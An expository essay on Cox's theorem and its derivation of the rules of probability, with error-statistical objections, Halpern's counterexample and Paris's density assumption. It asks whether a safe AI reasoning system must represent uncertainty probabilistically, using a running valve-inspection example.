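# Cox's Theorem, the Error-Statistical Objections, and Whether a Safe Reasoning System Must Use Probability

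## What does it mean to represent uncertainty with probability?

In 1946, the American physicist Richard T. Cox published a theorem about plausibility, meaning how credible a statement is given some information. He began without assuming any rules for grading plausibility, then set a few consistency requirements, such as that two valid ways of working out the same plausibility must agree. He argued that any grading that meets these requirements must follow the rules of probability, perhaps after a change of scale. Engineers, statisticians and AI researchers have since used Cox's theorem to argue that probability is the only rational way to handle uncertainty.

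Error statisticians, most notably the philosopher Deborah Mayo, disagree. They hold that a claim becomes warranted by surviving tests that would probably have exposed its errors, and that this warrant is not a degree of probability. The dispute matters in practice because anyone designing a machine that must reason dependably has to decide how it should represent uncertainty.

### A valve and an imperfect test

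Suppose an automatic inspection system checks whether each valve leaving a factory is faulty. Past records show that 2% of valves are faulty. The system runs a pressure test, which raises an alarm for 90% of faulty valves and 5% of sound ones. If the test raises an alarm for a valve, how credible is it that the valve is faulty?

A probability function assigns every statement a number from 0 to 1, with certainties getting 1. When two statements A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, a property called additivity. For example, a valve is either faulty or sound and never both, so the two probabilities must add to 1. If the probability of "faulty" is 2%, the probability of "sound" must be 98%.

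The alarm brings in conditional probability. $P(A \mid B)$ stands for the probability of A given that B is true, and the product rule connects it with "and":

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B)$$

The probability that a valve is faulty and sets off the alarm is therefore 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the probability that it is sound and sets off the alarm is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. Every alarm falls into exactly one of these cases, so the probability of an alarm is 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067.

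Now, "faulty and alarm" is the same statement as "alarm and faulty", and the product rule can split it either way round. Setting the two versions equal and dividing by the probability of an alarm gives Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{alarm})} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 0.27$$

Counting valves gives the same answer. Of 10,000 valves, 200 are faulty, and 180 of those trigger the alarm. The other 9,800 are sound, but 490 of them also trigger it. So 180 of the 670 valves that trigger the alarm are faulty, about 27%. Of the 9,330 that don't trigger it, 20 are faulty, about 0.2%.

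People often expect a figure closer to 90%, because they confuse the probability of an alarm given a fault with the probability of a fault given an alarm. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives a similar medical example. A disease affects 1% of patients, and a test detects 95% of cases but also flags 15% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has about a 6% chance of having the disease.

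Whether to scrap the flagged valve depends on costs as well as on the 27% probability that it is faulty. If installing a faulty valve costs a hundred times as much as scrapping a sound one, scrapping is cheaper on average for any valve whose probability of being faulty exceeds about 1%, so it makes sense to scrap the flagged valve and keep those that passed.

### Degrees of belief and rates of error

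The 27% and the 5% are probabilities of different things. The 5% is how often the test would raise a false alarm if it were run repeatedly on sound valves, about one time in twenty. We can state this rate without having any opinion about the valve now on the bench. Statisticians call it an error probability, meaning how often a method would give a wrong result if a stated hypothesis (here, "the valve is sound") were true. The 27% is a measure of how credible a hypothesis about one particular valve is, given one particular alarm.

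*Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* (Mayo and Cox, 2006) traces these uses to two traditions. (This Cox is the statistician David Cox, not the physicist of the theorem.) One starts from the degree of confidence in a proposition, which varies with the evidence, and the other from the relative frequency of an event in a series of repetitions. Mayo and Cox work in the frequency tradition, where a probability attached to a significance test is the share of hypothetical repetitions in which the test would reject a true hypothesis.

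The difference hardly shows in the factory example. The 2% is itself a frequency, so the 27% is also the share of flagged valves that turn out to be faulty, and a frequentist can accept it as that. The difference is clearer when the question is whether a new valve design has a flaw that will make every unit crack in the cold. The design either has the flaw or doesn't, and there is no population of similar designs to count. To calculate a probability for the flaw after the tests, we need a probability from before the tests, called a prior. A Bayesian will supply one, because the Bayesian approach, as Peharz (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, permits probabilities on essentially any uncertain quantity, whether or not anything about it repeats. A frequentist will not, and will instead report how often such tests would miss the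 flaw if it were there.

Cox's theorem applies only to the use of probability to represent degrees of belief. Error rates don't need such a theorem because they are proportions, and proportions add by simple counting. People dispute whether degrees of belief must also behave like proportions, and whether evidence should be expressed as degrees of belief at all. Probabilism is the view that it should, either as the probability of a hypothesis or as a change in that probability.

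### Inside the system, in its reports, and in claims about it

For a machine, we also need to distinguish three uses of probability. The inspection system may store a probability, such as 0.27 for "faulty", and calculate with it. It may report one to the operator, such as "27% likely to be faulty". Or the manufacturer may state one about the system, for instance that it lets through fewer than one faulty valve in a thousand. None of these requires the others. For example, a device that rejects every valve that sets off the alarm neither stores nor reports a probability, but its maker can still measure how often it fails.

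Recent writing on AI has examples of each. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses the internal state, and argues that an AI system that does science should normally hold a degree of belief in each hypothesis rather than just label it "true" or "false". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, discusses claims that people make about AI systems from outside. He cites a study in which one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and another put it at 0.25.

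Language models' reports can differ from their internal states, and here we need to distinguish calibration from coherence, two standards for judging probabilities. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% are true. A set of degrees of belief is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. A system can be calibrated without being useful. If the inspection system reported "2% likely to be faulty" for every valve, with or without an alarm, it would be perfectly calibrated on the factory's output but would not help the operator find the faulty valves. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes this point about constant predictors and also tests coherence directly.

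Matta and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, questions that take two steps to answer, and then gave it the second step alone, with the correct answer to the first step supplied. They sampled sixteen answers to each question and took the share that agreed as the model's confidence. Anyone who gets the whole question right must also get the second step right, so a coherent reasoner can never be more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone. On 31% of the questions, the model was.

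Some of the smaller reversals are presumably noise, given only sixteen samples, though the paper describes the drops as frequent and substantial. Matta and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that nobody can read the model's beliefs from its weights. A reversal may therefore mean that the beliefs are incoherent, or only that the spread of sampled answers reflects them poorly. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence in words, the violations fell to 4.9%, but this was because the stated figures bunched so close to certainty that one had little room to exceed another, not because the model's reasoning improved.

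*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that uses probability in all three places. Its core component, the Predictor, learns to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' theorem would yield from a prior and a large body of data. Software around the Predictor reports its answer as a probability, or withholds the answer if releasing it looks too risky. The paper also claims that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor.

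### What "reliable" and "safe" require

A reliable system is one that is seldom wrong where it matters, which a simple count of errors doesn't measure. If an alarm counts as a verdict that the valve is faulty, the pressure test is wrong about 510 valves in 10,000, with 490 false alarms and 20 missed faults. A system that approved every valve without testing it would be wrong about only 200, but no sensible buyer would choose it, because all 200 would be faulty valves sent to customers.

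A system is safe if its harm stays below a stated level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites aviation's standard of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and concedes that nobody is close to quantifying the risks of AI that precisely. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if deploying it would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability. They calculate that probability from the same Bayesian estimate that the Predictor learns to approximate, so the guarantee does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal.

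For the valves, suppose the stated limit is one faulty valve per thousand installed. A single test is not enough to meet it, because 20 faulty valves remain among 9,330, or about two per thousand. If every valve has to pass the test twice, and the second result is independent of the first, then 2 faulty valves remain among roughly 8,850, which is well under the limit. But if the 20 missed valves all have a hairline crack that the test cannot detect, the second round removes none of them and the rate stays above the limit.

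### The claim that only probability will do

Eighty years on, authors still cite Cox's theorem as proof that reasoning under uncertainty must use probability. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026) begins from safety-critical engineering decisions and describes Bayesian probability theory as "mathematically proven as the unique, consistent approach" to inference under uncertainty. De Vries, writing about robots, tells engineers that if they accept Cox's axioms, they "must" process new information by the sum and product rules. He adds that any non-Bayesian machine learning would violate those axioms. Peharz concludes that anyone who accepts the theorem's assumptions is "de facto forced to accept probability" to stay compatible with logic.

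The claim also appears outside engineering. Some legal scholars hold that courts compare the plausibility of rival stories and do not calculate probabilities. In *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, Lazic (2026) argues in response that these comparisons are ratios of probabilities if they meet minimal standards of consistency.

Peharz and de Vries say that probability follows if one accepts the assumptions. The sentence from Ranftl and colleagues omits this condition, although a footnote later in their article lists what Cox assumed: that real numbers represent degrees of belief, that the system reduces to ordinary logic when everything is certain, and that equivalent lines of reasoning give equal results. Nearly all the disputes are about these assumptions, and de Vries's list of them is slightly different. A theorem can prove that probability follows from the assumptions, but not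 that a reasoner has to accept them.

### From the theorem to the safe machine

Getting from Cox's mathematics to a conclusion about machines takes an argument of four steps:

1. The theorem is valid: any grading of plausibility that meets Cox's requirements agrees, after a change of scale, with a probability function.
2. Those requirements bind any reasoner, human or artificial.
3. What the requirements govern, the credibility of statements on given information, is what evidence supplies.
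4. So a system whose reasoning must be safe has to represent its uncertainty with probability.

Whether the theorem is valid is a mathematical matter, and turns on whether Cox stated every assumption that his proof uses.

It is harder to say whether everyone must accept the requirements. One is that a single number expresses how plausible a statement is, which Lohn challenges with an example. A die has six faces and you have seen three, one with a star and two blank. Going by the faces you have seen, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. The evidence entitles you to only 1/6 confidence that a star will come up, since you know of only one star. If you ask instead whether a star could come up, the answer is 4/6, since four faces might have one. Lohn thinks questions about AI catastrophe are mostly of this sort, with ignorance outweighing randomness, and that a single probability hides the difference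 between the two.

A defender of Cox can reply that we should assign probabilities to the three hidden faces too. The answer is 1/3 if each has a one-in-three chance of bearing a star, and 5/12 if each has an even chance. Either assumption gives a single number, but that number depends on a guess about faces nobody has seen.

Error statisticians disagree with the third step. They can accept that any grades of credibility should follow Cox's rules and still deny that evidence provides such grades. They judge the evidence for a claim by severity, which is the probability that a test would have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

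Two papers give reasons to believe the last step, which concerns safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system that ignores uncertainty tends to be overconfident, which is hazardous. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, a system that accepts only the other explanation will take the action, while a system that averages over both will estimate a substantial risk. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that nobody can test every case in a complex environment, so a proof that a learning system respects some further constraint, such as the laws of probability, may justify more confidence in the untested cases.

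However, the rules of probability constrain a reasoner less than the word "rational" suggests. Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, accepts Cox's premises for the sake of argument and finds that they imply very little about how to build a reasoning system. Six pieces of evidence can be present or absent in 64 combinations, and the rules allow any 64 numbers between 0 and 1 as the probabilities of a conclusion given each combination. The theorem shows that some probabilistic model fits a consistent reasoner, but not that the model is good or small enough to use. An inspection system that assumed one valve in 10,000 was faulty, when the true figure was 200, would apply Bayes' theorem correctly after an alarm, calculate a 0.2% probability that the valve was faulty, and install it.

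The conclusion also leaves open where in the system the probabilities have to be. The factory can meet its limit of one in a thousand by testing every valve twice and scrapping any that sets off an alarm, without calculating a probability. But the manufacturer needs a probability to show that the limit holds, and needs evidence that the two tests do not miss the same valves.

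## How did Cox derive the rules of probability?

### Rules that do not rest on frequencies

Counting justifies the rules of probability for error rates, but not for the credibility of a claim such as "this valve design has a flaw". In *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, Van Horn (2003) describes a frequentist's natural objection, which is to ask why rules for relative frequencies should also suit degrees of plausibility. Cox (1946) had already offered an answer in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, where he derived the same rules from requirements on reasonable expectation that do not mention frequencies.

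Fifteen years later, Cox expanded the argument into a short book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961). It begins with the Victorian logician John Venn, who doubted that one set of laws could cover uncertain reasoning from testimony, memory, analogy and long calculations. Cox replied that these kinds of reasoning have a common structure. For example, every addition in a bank statement is another chance to make a mistake, so the longer the statement, the less we should trust its final balance. Similarly, a long run of luck at dice is less likely than a short one because any throw can end it.

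Testimony works the same way. The medieval travel writer Sir John Maundeville reported that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. To believe him, we must think it likely that he was remembering and not inventing, that his memory was sound if he was remembering, and that he or his informants had really seen the Ark if both are true. How credible the whole story is depends on how credible each part is, given the parts before it.

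The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1996) turned Cox's argument into a design problem. In *Probability Theory*, he imagines a robot whose brain we can design, and asks what rules it should use to reason from incomplete information. He calls his requirements "desiderata" instead of axioms because they describe what we want the robot to do and don't assert that anything is true. It is then a mathematical question whether any robot could satisfy them all, and whether they leave any choice about its rules. Using a robot also lets him avoid arguments about how human brains work, and a reader who dislikes the robot can design a different one.

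### The requirements

Let $(A \mid C)$ stand for the plausibility of statement A given information C. For now this is just a grade, with no rules attached. Cox, Jaynes and Van Horn word their assumptions differently, but all of them use these four:

1. A single real number represents the plausibility of a statement on given information, and a larger number means greater plausibility.
2. Plausibilities agree with ordinary logic. Logically equivalent statements have the same plausibility, and all certain statements share the highest value.
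3. The plausibility of A fixes the plausibility of not-A. In symbols, $(\text{not-}A \mid C) = S[(A \mid C)]$ for some function S. This is the negation rule.
4. The plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A together fix the plausibility of "A and B". In symbols, $(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = F[(A \mid C), (B \mid A, C)]$ for some function F. This is the conjunction rule.

S must decrease, since a statement and its negation cannot both become more plausible. F must increase with each of its inputs. Neither requirement involves addition or multiplication yet.

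Jaynes defends using real numbers on practical grounds, because the robot has to store each plausibility as some physical quantity, such as a voltage or a binary number. He admits that human attitudes to a statement have other dimensions, such as whether it is important or welcome, but he leaves those to future designers. Most philosophical objections to Cox are to representing plausibility with a single number and to the negation rule that goes with it.

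The conjunction rule uses the plausibility of B given A, not just that of B, because the separate plausibilities of A and B don't determine how plausible it is that both are true. In Jaynes's example, it is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, quite plausible that they have black hair, and reasonably plausible that they have both. It is also quite plausible that their left eye is blue and quite plausible that their right eye is brown, but hardly plausible that both are true.

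Van Horn considers whether the plausibility of "A and B" could depend on a different combination of inputs from Cox's. He starts with four candidate inputs: the plausibilities of A, of B, of A given B, and of B given A. Allowing for symmetry, these make nine different combinations, five of which lead to contradictions or absurd results. He keeps the simplest of the remaining four, which is Cox's, but concedes that he has no compelling argument against the other three, which only add further inputs to the ones Cox uses.

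### Why "and" becomes multiplication

Suppose we want the plausibility that three statements about a valve are all true: the valve has a crack (A), the test raises an alarm (B), and the operator removes the valve (C). Let x be the plausibility of A given the background information, y the plausibility of B given A, and z the plausibility of C given A and B.

We can treat "B and C" as one statement and join A to it. The plausibility of "B and C", given A, is F(y, z), so the answer is F(x, F(y, z)). Or we can treat "A and B" as one statement, with plausibility F(x, y), and then join C to it, which gives F(F(x, y), z). The grouping makes no difference to what we are claiming, so the answers must agree:

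$$F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)$$

This condition excludes a great many rules, though it looks weak. Suppose F took the average of its inputs, and let x = 0.2, y = 0.8 and z = 0.6. Averaging 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.7, and averaging that with 0.2 gives 0.45. With the other grouping, averaging 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.5, and averaging that with 0.6 gives 0.55. So a robot that averaged would assign two plausibilities to the same statement, while one that multiplied would get 0.096 with either grouping.

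Multiplication isn't the only rule that passes, but under Cox's assumptions every other rule that passes is multiplication on a different scale. More exactly, there is a steadily increasing function w for which

$$w(F(x, y)) = w(x)\,w(y)$$

In other words, we can convert every plausibility with w and then simply multiply.

Cox proves this with calculus. Write $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the rates at which F changes with its first and second inputs, G for the ratio $F_2/F_1$, and v for F(y, z). Differentiating the grouping equation with respect to x and to y, then dividing one result by the other, gives

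$$G(x, v)\,F_1(y, z) = G(x, y)$$

and multiplying both sides by G(y, z) gives

$$G(x, v)\,F_2(y, z) = G(x, y)\,G(y, z)$$

Now differentiate the upper equation with respect to z and the lower one with respect to y. The left-hand sides become identical. The right-hand side of the upper equation becomes zero, because z doesn't appear in it. So G(x, y)G(y, z) does not change when y changes, which means that y must cancel out of the product. That happens only if $G(x, y) = a\,H(x)/H(y)$ for some constant a and some function H. Putting this back into the equations gives $F_1(y, z) = H(v)/H(y)$ and $F_2(y, z) = a\,H(v)/H(z)$, and therefore

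$$\frac{dv}{H(v)} = \frac{dy}{H(y)} + a\,\frac{dz}{H(z)}$$

If we define w so that its logarithm is the integral of 1/H, integrating both sides gives $w(v) = w(y)\,w(z)^a$. We can absorb the constant of integration into w. Applying the grouping equation again gives w(z) the power $a^2$ in one grouping and $a$ in the other, so $a$ must be 1.

Cox's proof requires F to have derivatives. The mathematician János Aczél later weakened this requirement to continuity. F must also be strictly increasing, because otherwise taking the smaller of the two plausibilities would pass the grouping test too. The density assumption requires the plausibilities in use to come arbitrarily close to every value in their range.

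On the converted scale, certainty is always 1 and impossibility is always 0. If A is certain, "A and B" is equivalent to B, so multiplying w(B) by w(A) must leave w(B) unchanged, which makes w(A) 1. If A is impossible, "A and B" is impossible whatever B is, so multiplying w(A) by any w(B) must leave w(A) unchanged, which makes w(A) 0.

### Why the plausibilities of A and not-A add up to one

From here on, let x and y be plausibilities on the converted scale, and let S be the negation rule on that scale. Denying a statement twice brings back the original, so

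$$S(S(x)) = x$$

The familiar S(x) = 1 − x passes this test, but so does S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), which also falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1. To choose between them, Cox combines negation with the multiplication rule he has just derived.

Jaynes makes this step with pairs of statements in which at least one must be true. For example, suppose a valve can have a crack or a leak, but never both. Let A be "no crack", with plausibility x, and B be "no leak", with plausibility y. The valve is sound if A and B are both true.

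Starting from A, the plausibility that the valve is sound is x times the plausibility of "no leak" given "no crack". We can find the latter by negating "leak" given "no crack". Since a leaking valve never has a crack, "a leak and no crack" is the same statement as "a leak", which has plausibility S(y). By the multiplication rule, the plausibility of a leak given no crack is then S(y)/x. So the plausibility of "sound" is x times S(S(y)/x). Starting from B, the same steps give y times S(S(x)/y). The results have to agree:

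$$x\,S\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{x}\right) = y\,S\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{y}\right)$$

Let x = 0.5 and y = 0.8. With S(x) = 1 − x, both routes give 0.3. With S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), the route from A gives 7/22, or about 0.318, while the route from B gives 28/85, or about 0.329. A robot using this second rule would contradict itself about whether the valve is sound, however small the difference.

To find every S that works, Cox differentiates the equation and rearranges the results until the same expression stands on both sides, with a different independent variable in each. An expression that stays equal while its variables move independently must be constant. Calling the constant c, he obtains

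$$x\,S''(x)\,S(x) = c\,[x\,S'(x) - S(x)]\,S'(x)$$

Integrating twice, and using the double-negation rule to fix the constants, leaves a single family of solutions:

$$S(x) = (1 - x^m)^{1/m}$$

where m is any positive number. We can check the family without calculus. Substituting it into the equation for the sound valve turns each side into $(x^m + y^m - 1)^{1/m}$, which doesn't change when x and y trade places.

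The solution says that $x^m$ and $S(x)^m$ add up to 1. So the converted plausibilities of A and not-A may not add up to 1 themselves, but their m-th powers do. Taking m-th powers does no damage to the multiplication rule, because the power of a product is the product of the powers. We can therefore define P as the m-th power of w and have both rules at once:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid A, C)$$

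$$P(A \mid C) + P(\text{not-}A \mid C) = 1$$

### From "and" and "not" to Bayes' theorem

"And" and "not" are enough to build every other logical combination, so there is no need for a separate assumption about "or". "A or B" is false only when not-A and not-B are both true. Its probability is therefore 1 minus the probability of "not-A and not-B", and repeated use of the two rules turns this into

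$$P(A \text{ or } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C) + P(B \mid C) - P(A \text{ and } B \mid C)$$

When A and B cannot both be true, the last term is zero, which leaves additivity. Most textbooks start by assuming additivity. Jaynes objects that this makes additivity look arbitrary, when it follows from simple requirements of consistency.

Bayes' theorem then follows from the product rule, just as it did for the valves:

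$$P(A \mid B, C) = P(A \mid C)\,\frac{P(B \mid A, C)}{P(B \mid C)}$$

This same formula raised the probability of a faulty valve from 2% to 27% after an alarm, but it now applies to statements with no cases to count, such as "this design has a flaw".

Jaynes uses the formula to check that the robot reasons sensibly. Suppose A is "it will rain by ten o'clock" and B is "the sky will cloud over before then", so that A implies B. Most people who saw clouds would think rain more plausible than before, though the clouds don't prove it is coming. The formula matches this judgment because P(B | A, C) is 1 and P(B | C) is at most 1, so learning B can only raise the probability of A or leave it unchanged.

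The formula also shows that B can make A much more probable only if B was very improbable beforehand, since P(B | A, C) cannot exceed 1. Jaynes describes a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The man might own the shop and be rescuing his stock on the way home from a costume party, but the policeman is nearly certain that he is a thief. That can be reasonable because policemen hardly ever see an innocent person do this. If they saw it several times every night, and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon stop paying attention.

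### A machine that stores squared probabilities

Cox's result holds only "up to a change of scale". Cox compares plausibility to the steepness of a staircase, which a builder can measure as an angle or as the ratio of a step's height to its depth, getting different numbers for the same steepness.

Suppose that the valve inspection system stores the square of each probability. A statement with probability 0.8 has the stored value 0.64, and its negation, with probability 0.2, has the stored value 0.04. These add up to 0.68, so the stored numbers break the ordinary rule for negation. But the system can still follow Cox's requirements, with

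$$F(x, y) = xy \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(x) = (1 - \sqrt{x})^2$$

The conjunction rule is plain multiplication, because the product of two squares is the square of the product. The negation rule takes the square root, subtracts it from 1 and squares the result. This negation rule is the member of Cox's family with m = 1/2.

When processing an alarm, the system would calculate the value of "A or B" for mutually exclusive statements A and B by adding the square roots of their values and then squaring the total.

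| Statement | Probability | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, before the test | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Alarm, given faulty | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and alarm | 0.018 | 0.000324 |
| Sound and alarm | 0.049 | 0.002401 |
| Alarm | 0.067 | 0.004489 |
| Faulty, given alarm | 0.27 | 0.072 |

The last stored value is 0.000324 divided by 0.004489, or about 0.072, and its square root is the same 27% as before. If the factory scraps any valve whose probability of being faulty exceeds 1%, this machine has to scrap any valve whose stored value exceeds 0.0001. It then makes the same decision about every valve as a machine that stores ordinary probabilities. In the sense that matters to Cox's theorem, it reasons with probabilities. An engineer who took 0.072 for a probability, though, would badly underestimate the chance of a fault.

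On other scales, the rules look even less like the usual ones. If a machine stores odds, so that a probability of 0.8 becomes 4 (four to one on), its negation rule is S(x) = 1/x and its conjunction rule is F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y). If it stores logarithms of probabilities, its conjunction rule is addition. All of these machines use the same theory. Cox's requirements exclude a machine whose numbers can't all be turned into probabilities by a single conversion. Suppose a machine gave two statements the same plausibility, 0.64, but gave the negation of one 0.04 and the negation of the other 0.30. The plausibility of a statement would then no longer determine that of its negation, and no change of scale could fix that.

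### What the theorem leaves open

Cox's rules extend additivity from two mutually exclusive statements to any finite number of them, but not to an infinite list. Suppose the robot knows only that someone has picked a whole number, and it gives every number the same probability. That probability cannot be positive, because enough copies of it would add up to more than 1. So each number gets zero, although "it is some whole number" gets 1. Andrei Kolmogorov's standard axioms forbid this by requiring countable additivity, which means that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive statements must add up to the probability that one of them is true. Cox's requirements allow it. Jaynes avoids this problem by accepting infinite sets only as well-behaved limits of finite ones, but that policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The problem doesn't arise for a machine that handles a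 fixed, finite set of statements.

A more practical gap, which Jaynes acknowledges, is that the robot can use the rules to calculate some probabilities from others but not to choose its starting probabilities. He therefore adds a requirement that equivalent states of knowledge receive equivalent plausibilities. Suppose that exactly one of n statements is true, and the robot's information gives it no reason to favour any of them. If we swap the labels on two statements, the robot's state of knowledge is equivalent to what it was before, so it must give the same probability as before to whichever statement now has the first label. That is the other statement, so the two must have equal probabilities. Repeating the argument for every pair gives each statement a probability of 1/n.

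This works only when the information gives no reason to favor one statement over another. Jaynes says that turning more complicated information into numbers is an open-ended research problem. Van Horn also treats starting probabilities as a separate issue from the theorem, and notes that Bayesians have many methods for representing ignorance and haven't agreed on one.

The choice of starting probability can affect the conclusion more than the test does. Suppose a robot knows how often the pressure test errs but has never seen the factory's records. If it treats "faulty" and "sound" as interchangeable, it gives each a probability of 1/2. After an alarm, it uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of "faulty" to 0.45/0.475, or about 95%. The robot that has read the records arrives at 27%, though both have followed Cox's rules.

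For Cox, a probability relates a conclusion to a hypothesis, and the hypothesis may include assumptions made for the sake of argument, even false ones. The 95% follows correctly from a starting assumption that is wrong for this factory. Further checks for consistency would not expose the mistake, and to find it someone would have to take the flagged valves apart and count the faulty ones.

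## Which extra assumptions does the proof need?

Cox's theorem needs assumptions beyond the negation rule and the conjunction rule, although it is often summarized as showing that anyone who accepts those two rules must reason with probabilities. Some consistent ways of grading plausibility obey both rules but can't be converted into probabilities. Excluding them takes further assumptions, which Cox never collected in one place.

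### A machine with three grades

In 1990, the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade gave an example with these two rules:

$$F(x, y) = \min(x, y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(x) = 1 - x$$

A very crude inspection system shows how such an example can work. It gives 0 to any statement that its information rules out, 1 to any statement that its information guarantees, and 1/2 to everything else. If a statement is uncertain, so is its negation, and both get 1/2, which fits S(x) = 1 − x. If A is uncertain, and B is still uncertain given A, then "A and B" is possible but not guaranteed, so it also gets 1/2, the minimum of the two grades. Taking the minimum also gives the correct grade for the other combinations.

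Suppose a valve must be exactly one of sound, cracked or leaking. "Sound", "cracked" and "leaking" each get the grade 1/2, and so does "cracked or leaking". If some change of scale turned these grades into probabilities, "cracked" and "cracked or leaking" would have the same probability, so "leaking" would have probability 0. Since "sound" and "cracked" have the same grade as "leaking", all three would have probability 0, which is impossible because one of them must be true.

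Taking the minimum passes the grouping test from Cox's derivation, so this system never gives the same statement two different grades. Cox rules out the minimum only by requiring F to be twice differentiable, which the minimum is not. Later authors rule it out by requiring F to increase strictly. The minimum of 0.5 and y stays at 0.5 when y rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so it fails that requirement too. In the 1980s, several AI researchers published versions of the theorem that relied on conditions of this kind.

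### Halpern's twelve cases

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) that smoothness and strict increase are not enough either. He imagines twelve possible cases, $w_1$ to $w_{12}$, exactly one of which is true, and gives each a weight. He first calculates the plausibility of a statement on given information as in ordinary probability, dividing the total weight of the cases that fit both by the total weight of the cases that fit the information.

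He then moves a tiny weight, δ × 10¹⁸, from $w_{10}$ to $w_{11}$ when the information leaves $w_{10}$, $w_{11}$ and $w_{12}$ all open. When the information rules out any of those three, he uses the original weights.

In each row of this table, the information is that the true case is one of the three listed.

| Cases | Weights | It is one of the first two | It is the first, given that it is one of the first two | It is the first |
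|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| $w_4, w_5, w_6$ | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| $w_7, w_8, w_9$ | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| $w_{10}, w_{11}, w_{12}$ | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Every row fixes one value of F. For example, "it is $w_1$" means the same as "it is $w_1$ or $w_2$, and it is $w_1$", so the conjunction rule requires F(5/11, 3/5) = 3/11. Now apply the grouping test to 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5:

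$$F\!\left(\tfrac{11}{19}, F\!\left(\tfrac{5}{11}, \tfrac{3}{5}\right)\right) = F\!\left(\tfrac{11}{19}, \tfrac{3}{11}\right) = \tfrac{3}{19}$$

$$F\!\left(F\!\left(\tfrac{11}{19}, \tfrac{5}{11}\right), \tfrac{3}{5}\right) = F\!\left(\tfrac{5}{19}, \tfrac{3}{5}\right) = \tfrac{3 - \delta}{19}$$

The results differ depending on how F's inputs are grouped, so F is not associative. Multiplication is associative on any scale, so no change of scale can turn this F into multiplication or these plausibilities into probabilities.

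They are otherwise well behaved. The negation rule is S(x) = 1 − x. On any fixed information, the plausibilities of mutually exclusive statements add, because $w_{11}$ increases by exactly as much as $w_{10}$ decreases. Halpern also proves that F can be infinitely differentiable, and strictly increasing wherever its inputs are positive. This is possible because twelve cases produce only finitely many pairs of plausibilities, and a smooth, increasing surface can pass through finitely many points as long as their heights rise in the right order.

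Halpern makes δ so small that it never reverses the ranking of two plausibilities. With these weights, δ has to be smaller than 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer would store 3 − δ as 3. Halpern conjectures that any plausibilities satisfying Cox's assumptions are in some sense close to probabilities, though he doesn't say how close. His example therefore refutes a proof without providing a method that anyone would want to use instead of probability.

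### Where the proof breaks down

Cox argued for associativity on the grounds that both groupings give the plausibility of the same three statements together, so they must agree. But this argument covers only numbers x, y and z that are the plausibilities of A, of B given A, and of C given A and B, for some statements A, B and C.

In Halpern's example, 11/19 is followed by 5/11 in a chain among $w_4$, $w_5$ and $w_6$, and 5/11 is followed by 3/5 in a chain among $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. No chain contains all three numbers. The two ways of grouping them therefore never give plausibilities for the same statement, and a machine using these plausibilities would never contradict itself. Cox's calculus needs the grouping equation to hold across a continuous range of values, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee that.

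Jaynes's version has the same gap. Terenin and Draper point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) that he insisted on starting from finite sets of statements, but that his proof relies on a lemma that can hold only if a particular set is infinite.

### The density assumption

The mathematician Jeff Paris closed the gap in 1994 with the density assumption. Under this assumption, for any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error, however small, there is a chain of statements in which the plausibilities of A, of B given A, and of C given A and B are each within that margin of the corresponding number. Because chains come arbitrarily close to every triple and F is continuous, the grouping equation must hold for every triple. The same assumption extends the equations for S to all values.

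Paris's other conditions are mild by comparison. Plausibilities run from 0 for the impossible to 1 for the certain, S decreases, and F is continuous and strictly increases for positive inputs. In his follow-up note, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern calls Paris's proof the only correct and rigorous one he knows, but he doesn't find the density assumption natural. Paris had already admitted that this assumption isn't very appealing.

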